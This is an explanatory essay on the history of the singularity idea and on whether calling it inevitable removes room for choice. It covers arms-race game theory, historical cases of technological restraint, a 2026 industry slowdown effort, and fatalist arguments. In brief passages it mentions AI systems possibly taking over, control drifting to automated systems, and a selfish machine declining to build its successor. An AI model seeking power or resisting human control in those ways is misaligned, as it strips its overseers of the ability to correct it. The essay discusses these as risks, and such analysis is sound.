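# Why belief in an inevitable singularity has not led people to understand its consequences or act on them

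## What is the singularity, and what does it mean to call it inevitable?

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which machines more intelligent than people drive change so fast that earlier ways of predicting human affairs stop working. Mathematicians raised the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, a science fiction writer gave it its present form in 1993, and an inventor later put a date on it. Some of these writers also called the singularity inevitable, meaning that it will happen whatever people decide. This claim leaves open whether the result will be good or bad, so both hopeful and frightened people can accept it.

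A superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses people in nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is the process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones, at increasing speed. In the usual account, the explosion produces the superintelligence, and the singularity is what then happens to human affairs. But engineers might instead reach superintelligence slowly, by their own efforts, without an explosion.

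### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who did early work on game theory and computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence in a long memoir and is not about thinking machines. Ulam did not make clear which of the two men chose the word, but later writers credit von Neumann. One of them, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), conceded in *Technological Singularity* that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

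In his 1955 Fortune essay *Can we survive technology*, von Neumann described a world "both undersized and underorganized" for the progress taking place in it. He argued that suppressing one obnoxious technology would not help, because the branches of technology are so intertwined that only "a total elimination of all technological progress" would work (passage reproduced on organism.earth).

The British statistician I. J. Good brought thinking machines into the idea of the singularity. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined engineers starting with a machine about as intelligent as a small lizard. For many times the money, they could probably build one at the level of a human baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They would then teach the machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it work on a bigger and much more economical successor. Good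 guessed that this would happen in 1978, but said he might be wrong.

Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His "ultraintelligent machine" is what people now call a superintelligence, and in the same paper he named the intelligence explosion. The argument has four steps:

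1. People build a machine that far surpasses any human being at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine can design a better machine than people can.
3. The new machine is a better designer too, so the one it designs is better again.
4. Abler designers need less time for each round, and people fall behind because they have nothing left to contribute.

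Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this condition, but many others omit it.

Whether the process explodes depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose each machine is 50 percent better at design than the one before, and the first redesign takes two years. If every redesign is equally hard, the second takes sixteen months, the third takes under eleven, and any number of rounds fits within six years. If each redesign is also 50 percent harder than the last, every round takes two years and the pace stays constant. If each is twice as hard as the last, the second takes two years and eight months, the third takes more than three and a half years, and the process slows down. Good's argument does not establish which case is correct. He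 allowed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it does not.

Vinge gave the singularity its modern meaning in a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to it; without that, progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches". He saw four ways to get there: computers could wake up with superhuman intelligence, large networks could do so together with their users, closer links with computers could make people superhumanly intelligent, or biology could improve the human brain. Minds greater than ours would then drive progress and soon create still greater ones, at which point "our old models must be discarded".

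In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) traced acceleration over a much longer period. He argued that evolution speeds up because it uses the products of each stage to make the next, and that technology continues the same process. Any single method of computing follows an S-shaped path, with a slow start, a steep climb and a levelling off. When one method reaches its limit, another takes over and the overall growth continues. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines of the twentieth century by the speed that $1,000 would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

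Kurzweil also offered a small mathematical model, in which V is the computing power that a dollar buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. It follows that dW/dt = kW, where k is a constant, so W grows exponentially. When he lets spending on computing grow exponentially as well, the growth rate itself rises. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it is doubtful that a given amount of computing always adds knowledge at the same rate, however much people already know. The same doubt applies to Good's redesigns, since each one may be harder than the last.

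Kurzweil's singularity also differs from Vinge's. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, so that civilisation remains human, and he does not expect anything to become infinite. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calls the word a metaphor for a change too radical for people to understand at their current level of intelligence.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call the singularity inevitable may mean any of three things, and it would take different evidence to prove each of them wrong.

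- It will happen whatever anyone does. No government, company or public could prevent it. A ban that worked and lasted would refute this.
- It will happen given present incentives. Money, military advantage and prestige push people to build abler machines, and will go on doing so while those rewards last. Someone who holds this view can consistently say that different incentives would lead to a different future.
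- It will happen by a certain date. This is a forecast, and the calendar will test it.

A person can consistently hold one of these views without accepting the others. For example, someone might think that nothing can stop the singularity but have no idea when it will come, or expect it by 2045 but believe that a treaty could prevent it.

The best-known claim that the singularity is inevitable is Vinge's: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he wrote, work towards it would continue. He thus thought that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible, but he was not sure that it was. He cited the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who both disputed that machines could think, and he described a workshop in August 1992 at which participants disagreed widely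 about hardware. Most thought machines would match the brain's raw computing power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed. If the minority was right, the computers of the day might have fallen short by a factor of ten billion, and hardware progress would level off before a singularity could happen.

Vinge's argument, however, is about incentives. He wrote that advances in automation bring such economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This means that nothing can stop the process only if no agreement could ever remove or restrain those incentives. Vinge attributed this to people's "natural competitiveness", but whether competition is that strong needs to be tested separately. He was less certain about the date, saying he would be surprised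 if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge argued that nobody can prevent the singularity, but he also wrote, "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared this to starting an avalanche, where a small push has large effects and it may be hard to know which push is right.

Kurzweil has asserted all three kinds of inevitability. In 2001 he wrote of "the inevitable emergence of computers" that match and then vastly exceed the human brain, and argued that companies will build more intelligent machines because they are worth more money. He wrote that nobody could halt this without repealing capitalism and "every visage of economic competition". He meant that as an absurdity, but it still describes what would stop it. Kurzweil (2005) went further in *A singularity q + a*, writing that the wars, intolerance and pollution of the twentieth century had "no effect" on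 the trend, and that objections to new technology are stones in a stream that flows around them. He answered the suggestion that perhaps we should not go down this road by saying it was a little late for that.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical essay, describes the law of accelerating returns as an attempt to prove the singularity "not just likely but inevitable". The record of the twentieth century is weaker proof of inevitability than it looks. The trend in computing survived the Depression and the Second World War, but neither was meant to stop it, and Kurzweil's own list of early computers includes a machine built to break German codes. This shows that the trend is robust against accidents, but not whether it would survive a deliberate and coordinated effort to halt it.

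Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, when he expects people to create machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the reasoning in his 2005 book, finds that the date rests largely on extrapolating hardware progress and on a guess at how much computation it would take to disrupt society. Hardware has since improved more slowly than he expected. In 2005 he wrote that the power of information technology, by price and many other measures, was doubling about every year. At that rate, the computing power a dollar buys would have grown about 260,000-fold in eighteen years. Kurzweil reports in his 2024 book that it had grown about 11,200-fold since 2005, and puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. This is still very fast exponential growth, but the growth rate has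 not kept rising as his model requires. Kurzweil still predicts the singularity for 2045.

Neither writer thought that an inevitable singularity would have an inevitable result. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that life will become profoundly better by 2045 if people meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, but that if they fail, "our very survival is in question". He had also supported giving up some narrow technologies, such as machines that can copy themselves in the wild. Anyone who believed either writer would have had a good deal to prepare for.

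### From hearing about it to doing something

Suppose the inevitability claim is true. It is then a fact about an event, and tells us nothing about what people know, feel or do. Between the event and any response to it lie several separate things:

- awareness, which is having heard of it;
- understanding, which is being able to say what would follow from it;
- concern, which is being worried by it;
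- salience, which is how high it ranks among everything else a person cares about, for example when voting;
- action, which is anything a person does about it, from preparing at home to pressing a government to act.

Surveys measure these separately because people can have one without the next. The order can also vary, since many people worry about things they could not explain.

An event can be bound to happen without anyone having heard of it, let alone understanding it or acting on it. The singularity is especially hard to understand because it is by definition the point where prediction fails. Vinge expected the idea to become commonplace, but thought that the event itself "may still be a great surprise and a greater unknown". Kurzweil, by contrast, believed people can already make "meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity". If Vinge was right, it is unfair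 to blame the public for not understanding what comes after the singularity, and we can only ask people to understand what leads up to it.

Believing that the singularity is inevitable also doesn't by itself give people a reason to worry. Readers who believe Kurzweil's account of the end of disease and poverty have reason to look forward to it. Even worried readers have more immediate concerns, such as paying rent, and a certain event decades away can easily seem less pressing than an uncertain one next month. To act, people need something to do that they think will help. If nothing can prevent the singularity, they can only prepare for it.

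People can be certain that something will happen and still not prepare for it. Everyone knows they will die, and most people know that someone will have to deal with what they leave behind. Yet *Experiences with estate planning and discussing end-of-life preferences* (Lin and Horowitz, 2025) reports that only 32 percent of 8,750 US adults surveyed had made a will and 20 percent had arranged their burial or funeral. Ignorance does not explain this well. *2026 Estate Planning Report* (LoCastro, 2026), a survey for the estate-planning company Trust & Will, found that most Americans know they should have an estate plan but the majority have not made one.

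Older people are more likely to have a will. About a third or fewer of people under 60 have one, compared with 46 percent of those in their 60s, 66 percent of those in their 70s and about eight in ten of those in their 80s or older. Death is as certain for a 30-year-old as for an 80-year-old, but much further away. Lin and Horowitz also found a difference by income. Among people aged 70 and over, 83 percent of those with upper incomes had a will, compared with 51 percent of those with lower incomes.

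Some of this delay is sensible. A healthy 25-year-old with no children and little property loses almost nothing by waiting to make a will. A will is also easy to make, because one person can do it alone, knows roughly what it should contain, and can expect it to work, none of which is true of preparing a society for superintelligence.

For decades the singularity was about as remote for most people as death is for a 25-year-old, and less certain. Those are becoming weaker reasons to ignore it. As of December 2026 no one has built a superintelligence, but AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there, so they already help to design their successors. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil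 2029 AGI Prediction*, an account of a podcast interview, reports that Kurzweil still predicts 2029 for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work) and 2045 for the singularity. The period in which Vinge expected it ends in 2030.

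## If it is coming anyway, is there anything left to decide?

People who call the singularity inevitable usually argue that so much is at stake that somebody will build superintelligence even if everyone else refuses. This is a claim about incentives, and evidence can count for or against it. Some of them also conclude that nothing anyone does will matter. That does not follow even if the singularity is certain, and the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered the same mistake in reasoning in the third century BC.

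### The argument from competition

Vinge had already called the singularity inevitable in 1983, but competition entered his case only ten years later, as Fisher and Severini point out in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of how people predict technological change. The 1993 argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or artistic advantage.
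2. The advantage is so large that at least one capable developer will pursue it, however frightened everyone is.
3. A ban stops only the developers who obey it.
4. So a ban can change who builds superhuman machines, but not whether somebody builds them.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is a prediction about how frightened people behave, and the third assumes that nobody can enforce a ban.

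A small example with invented numbers shows when these premises hold. Two developers, A and B, each choose to race or to hold back. They split a market worth 10 units equally if they make the same choice, but a developer that races alone takes all of it. Racing also risks a disaster in which each would lose 20 units, whoever caused it. The chance of disaster is 10 percent if one races and 20 percent if both do. A lone racer expects 10 − 2 = 8 units, while its rival expects to lose 2. If both race, each expects 5 − 4 = 1. The table lists A's result first.

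| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | −2, 8 |
| A races | 8, −2 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (8 against 5) or races (1 against −2). B faces the same choice, so both race and end up with 1 each, although each would have had 5 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither developer is greedy or reckless.

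A promise to hold back changes nothing here, because each side still gains by breaking it. Suppose instead that both sides sign an agreement with a penalty of 5 units for anyone caught racing. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the expected penalty is 2.5, and each side still gains by racing. If they catch four in five, it rises to 4, and holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. Fear can have the same effect without an agreement, but only if it is strong enough.

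| Situation | A's result if B holds back (A holds / A races) | A's result if B races (A holds / A races) | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, disaster risk 10% or 20% | 5 / 8 | −2 / 1 | Race |
| Agreement, half of cheats caught | 5 / 5.5 | −2 / −1.5 | Race |
| Agreement, four in five caught | 5 / 4 | −2 / −3 | Hold back |
| No agreement, both believe risk is 30% or 50% | 5 / 4 | −6 / −5 | Do what B does |
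| No agreement, both believe risk is 30% or 60% | 5 / 4 | −6 / −7 | Hold back |

With these numbers and no agreement, a developer should race whenever its own racing adds less than 25 percentage points to the chance of disaster, however high the total chance is. This explains how people can be terrified of a race and still take part. If five rivals are already racing, a sixth may believe that joining adds almost nothing to the risk. Vinge's claim that governments "in deadly fear" would carry on is plausible under those conditions, but much less plausible where two or three developers account for most of the danger.

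When each developer's best choice is to do what the other does, they no longer want to beat each other and only need to be confident about what the other will do. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, a post on a discussion forum, describes the AI race as this kind of situation, where everyone might privately think the race is madness but nobody wants to be the one who urges caution.

In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace argues that one side can in theory win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the advanced AI itself. A developer who believed that would see no prize to race for. The argument from competition therefore depends on what developers believe about the technology, which can change.

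Vinge also thought that competition would favour more dangerous designs, because any rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would leave it clearly less able than an unrestrained one. If so, a developer loses by being careful as well as by stopping, and an agreement would have to cover both whether developers build these machines and how they build them.

People inside the industry describe the same trap. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement in which the United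 States and China would lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust one another. Both proposals are meant to move the developers from the first row of the table to the third.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that societies leave valuable technologies alone all the time, which would be rare if competition were as strong as Vinge thought. Her examples include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She believes these have substantial economic value, yet people pursue them far more slowly than they could because of concerns about safety or ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing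 500,000 people a year worldwide. The scientists who first learned to recombine DNA organised a moratorium on their own work, followed by guidelines that prohibited some experiments.

Human genetic modification is one of her better examples, because a country that pursued it might become more competitive. Yet many countries barely pursue it, even without an explicit agreement among them. When a scientist in China edited babies' genes, the authorities imprisoned him.

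Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people assume, even where nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop it as a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. She suspects that people who think about AI risk have a habit of mind in which "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". Someone with this habit would conclude that any incentive to build AI must overwhelm every obstacle and that a temporary delay is worthless.

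Holding back doesn't always require a worldwide treaty, either. Hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone wants to, and few people wear Victorian dress in the street, even if they find it beautiful, because others would think it odd. Grace suggests similarly ordinary measures for AI: researchers could agree in advance when to pause a line of work, funders could move money to safer projects, and governments could restrict the supply of computing power.

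Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, collected military cases as well in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb with 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year AI programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

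Maas finds that some of these governments stopped because they thought the technology would not work or would cost too much, and others because of bureaucratic quarrels. In a few cases, they seem to have acted out of concern about the risks, because of treaty commitments or under public pressure. He also argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens, because unbuilt weapons are less well remembered than built ones and later observers tend to assume that a cancelled project could never have worked.

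That is a fair warning, but a list of restraint cases has the opposite bias, because its compiler was looking for them. In a comment on his survey, Maas said it had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much further analysis. Some look weak. For example, he attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time were also much worse than petrol engines at covering long distances. We would also need to count the failed attempts at restraint to know how often restraint works.

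### How well the cases match AI

Maas doubts that AI closely resembles his cases. Developers were more likely to abandon a technology on their own when it took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way. A nuclear-powered aircraft is useless until it flies, but AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next. Developers were also more likely to stop when a single institution controlled the technology and could cancel it, whereas several companies in at least two rival countries are developing advanced AI. Maas adds that AI lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible.

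The number of developers also matters because Vinge's argument requires only one of them to go ahead. Nuclear weapons exist even though most of the governments that considered them gave them up. Suppose ten developers could build superintelligence and each, deciding alone, has a 90 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, which leaves about a 65 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. These odds change if the developers decide together, or if a government or a chip supplier can stop several of them at once.

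Many of the cases are also delays. The strep A ban ended, and someone eventually developed penicillin. These cases are good evidence against the view that technology arrives at a fixed time whatever people want, but weaker evidence that people can keep a useful technology away forever. For some people who fear superintelligence, a delay would be enough. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that forecasts AI development, proposes postponing superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the group's researchers think that people cannot prevent it but can slow it down so that the world is ready.

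### Will there be a transformation at all?

Competition can only make developers build what is possible, and some critics doubt that AI will transform society as its developers expect. Fisher and Severini call these critics skeptics and their opponents transformationalists. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, hold that the transformation is certain, while weak ones hold that it is likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, thought it depended on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible. He thought both were likely but not guaranteed.

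Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge does not settle this dispute, because the camps disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows over the long term. As an early example of a confident prediction, they cite the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration" and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They also say that people who believe transformation is coming feel pressure to get there first. To that extent, believing that transformation is inevitable helps create the race that is supposed to prove it.

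The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put forward the best-known skeptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and whose effects will spread over decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They distinguish inventing new methods from building useful products, and both from the slower process in which people and organisations adapt to them. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Hospitals, courts and banks will likewise adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that what matters is how much power people choose to give AI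 systems. They reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt.

Developments in 2026 count against one part of their view, that methods will progress slowly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project report an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself may account for about 80 percent of the acceleration. All the forecasters now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI systems so good at research that it would rather keep them than the best human team. None of this shows that hospitals or courts will adapt faster than factories did. The disagreement is now largely about whether very capable AI systems could get around these obstacles, for example by doing the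 redesign themselves, or whether people would have to do it first, as with any other tool.

*Three AI Futures*, an opinion article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, expresses doubt about superintelligence but warns of a different singularity. It argues that companies and governments may drift into handing control to uncaring automated systems, even if no machine matches people in every ability. Its low assessment of language models is out of date, but the danger it describes never depended on them becoming superintelligent. People could reach that future without choosing it, by making many small decisions, each of which they could have made differently.

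Even the fastest forecasts leave room for choice. Lifland and colleagues predict superhuman AI researchers in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", so they are predicting what present incentives will produce. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, thinks AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. He responded by calling for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

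### The attempt to slow down in late 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down together. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies, arguing that an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly than competition requires is illegal and makes subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

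The plaintiffs oppose a private agreement between the companies to slow down, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and they accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. But a company that slows down alone gets the worst result in the first payoff table, so a ban on agreements would remove the easiest way out of the dilemma and leave the rest to governments. By early October no court had certified the case as a class action, as Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*.

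Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. Senators tried to provide one (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

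AI companies may not need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that they already have more room to do so than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether existing law already covers this cooperation or whether regulators should give clearer guidance.

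Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to areas such as alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

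The effect on when dangerous AI arrives looks much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland reports that the median delay in the AI Futures Project's model is two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run for 42 days but did not stop its research, so most of the progress continues.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of 14-day and 60-day waits. The 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short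 because researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while they wait. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving towards a cliff in fog. After seeing the numbers, he changed the reduced speed in his comparison from 50 to 85.

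Someone who believes the singularity is inevitable can find much support here. A company whose chief executive had publicly called for a slowdown gave up six weeks, kept its research going and gave the world a few extra days. Amodei himself calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. When the companies talked about slowing down together, customers sued them and the government accused them of protecting their own position.

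A critic of inevitability can point to the same events. Anthropic voluntarily accepted a disadvantage in a close race, which would be unlikely if Vinge's argument were right. The delay had a small effect because it was a small measure, and nobody has yet tried a large one. In the same model, a rule that applied throughout the period of rapid progress had a much larger effect than a single postponement. The obstacles to a joint slowdown include a court case, a president's opinion and a lack of inspectors, all of which people can change. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, whereas Kurzweil thought that stopping progress would require repealing capitalism.

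The critic has the stronger argument about what is possible, and the believer has the stronger argument about what is likely under present policies. It is too early to know how Anthropic's rivals will use the six weeks. If they race ahead, that would support the second premise of the argument from competition. If some also slow down, that would suggest that developers are closer to the situation in which each wants to do what the others do.

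### The idle argument

If all this is wrong and nothing can prevent the singularity, does it follow that there is no point in doing anything? Ancient philosophers called a general form of this reasoning the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. Cicero gives the example of a sick man in *On Fate*, written in 44 BC. The man is fated either to recover or not to recover, and whichever it is will happen whether or not he calls a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

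Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. According to Cicero, he distinguished between simple events and events that are fated together with something else. Socrates may be fated to die on a certain day whatever he does, but Laius cannot be fated to have a son whether or not he sleeps with a woman, nor Milo to wrestle at the Olympic games whether or not he has an opponent. If these things are fated, so are the actions that bring them about. In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor, so it doesn't follow that he will recover whether or not he calls one.

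The singularity is much more like Milo's wrestling match than like Socrates' death. Building superintelligence requires people to finance data centres, make chips and train models, so anyone who is sure it will come is predicting that people will keep doing these things. That prediction may be true, but it is about human choices, and the people making those choices have no reason to treat the singularity as something that happens to them from outside.

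The British philosopher Michael Dummett discussed a wartime version of the fatalist argument in his article *Bringing About the Past* (1964). An air-raid siren sounds in London, and a man sets off for the shelter. A fatalist tells him that either a bomb will kill him or it will not. If it will, his precautions are useless, and if it will not, they are unnecessary, so he may as well stay where he is.

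Dummett traced the error to the word "if". Suppose the man will survive. It follows, in a very weak sense, that if he takes no precautions he will survive, because he will not both take no precautions and die. But in that sense it also follows that if he does take precautions he will survive, so he can't learn from this what the precautions do. To show that they are unnecessary, the fatalist would need the stronger claim that the man would have survived even without them. That does not follow, since he may survive because he went to the shelter.

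One might object that if everything is fated, the decision to go to the shelter is fated too, and nobody decides anything. Cicero reports that the philosopher Carneades preferred this line of argument, and asked how anything could be in our power if earlier causes determine everything. That is a serious question about free will, but it does not arise from the inevitability claim, which concerns one future event and leaves open whether people are free in the rest of their lives.

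### What preparation could still change

Even if superintelligence is certain to arrive, the outcome can depend on what people do beforehand. They can influence when it comes, who controls it, how well developers test it and protect it from theft, and whether laws exist to share the gains. Vinge allowed for this influence in his comparison with an avalanche.

Suppose preparation raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 percent to 55 percent and never makes the outcome worse. Imagine 100 possible worlds. In 50 of them the outcome is good with or without preparation, and in 45 it is bad either way. In the other five, preparation turns a bad outcome into a good one. A fatalist who says afterwards that preparation made no difference will be right in 95 of the 100 worlds. Doing nothing is still bad advice, because nobody knows beforehand which world they live in.

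How much the five points are worth depends on what is at stake. With 8 billion people alive, a five-point rise in the chance of a good outcome means that 400 million more people get one, on average. If a good outcome is worth 100 units and a bad one nothing, it is worth giving up as much as 5 units to prepare. Someone could reasonably argue that preparing would take more than that, or that it would raise the chance by only half a point. Being certain that the singularity will arrive does not help to settle either question.

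One person's share of the effect is a harder problem. If a million people produce the five points in equal parts, each raises the chance of a good outcome by one in 20 million. If a good outcome is worth $10 million to one of these people, their contribution is worth 50 cents to them, too little to justify an afternoon spent writing to a legislator. A selfish person does better to stay at home whether or not the others act, which is the developers' dilemma with far more players.

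The calculation changes for someone who cares about other people. One chance in 20 million, applied to 8 billion people, means that on average 400 more of them will have a good outcome. Most individual efforts will probably achieve nothing, while a few will tip a vote or a company's decision. The average still applies to each effort if nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed.

It also matters whether the effort helps or harms. People disagree, for example, about whether slowing one country or company makes the world safer. If there is a 40 percent chance that a contribution does as much harm as it would otherwise do good, it loses four-fifths of its expected value. The 400 people become 80, and the 50 cents become 10. Learning more before acting can then be quite valuable.

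The shares are also unequal. If the 100 or so employees whom Anthropic moved to safety work produced a tenth of the five points, each would add one chance in 20,000, a thousand times as much as an ordinary member of the million. A legislator or a chip manufacturer could have a larger share still. Most people benefit most clearly from private actions, such as saving money or learning a skill that will stay useful, because they keep the whole benefit. These actions could soften the effects of a singularity on one household but would do little to change whether it goes well for everyone else.

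## Who saw it early, and why did so few others take notice?

Writers described the intelligence explosion, and the problem of controlling it, more than half a century before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few people outside a small circle of enthusiasts discussed it in that time. The enthusiasts explain this in several ways, mostly by blaming the public, academics or each other. Most people may also have had good reasons to pay no attention.

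### The early complaints

In 1965 Good found it "curious" that people made his point about the intelligence explosion "so seldom outside of science fiction". Fiction writers had made it before him, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives John Campbell's 1932 short story "The Last Evolution" as an early example. Good knew that his remarks might look fanciful, but wrote that they seemed "very real and urgent" to him.

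Good's example of a clever person who missed the point was the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who said on television in August 1962 that there was no sense in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money. But Bowden had not considered what the next machine would be like, and Good thought that if engineers could build the first, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price.

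In his 1962 essay, Good recalled that when engineers were building the first flexible computers, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. They judged by the machines they had seen, and at conferences they liked to repeat that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. He thought this cliché was becoming less convincing, since programs could already play draughts and prove elementary theorems.

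In 1993, Vinge believed that science fiction writers had been the first to feel the effects of the idea, because their job was to work out what technology would lead to and they increasingly ran into "an opaque wall across the future". He expected everyone else to notice later, as automation took over higher-level jobs. He predicted that critics of machine intelligence would "have good press" for some time, and he thought they would deserve it, because until computers matched the brain's raw power it was "probably foolish" to expect them to match its intelligence. He also forecast that the idea would become commonplace but the event would still come as a surprise, even to the researchers who set it off, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters.

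### What Americans thought in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report that they surveyed 2,000 US adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. Each person judged five of 15 global risks, meaning events that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. They estimated how likely each event was within ten years and rated how bad it would be on a scale up to 4, where 2 meant moderate and 3 severe. This table shows some of the average answers from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*.

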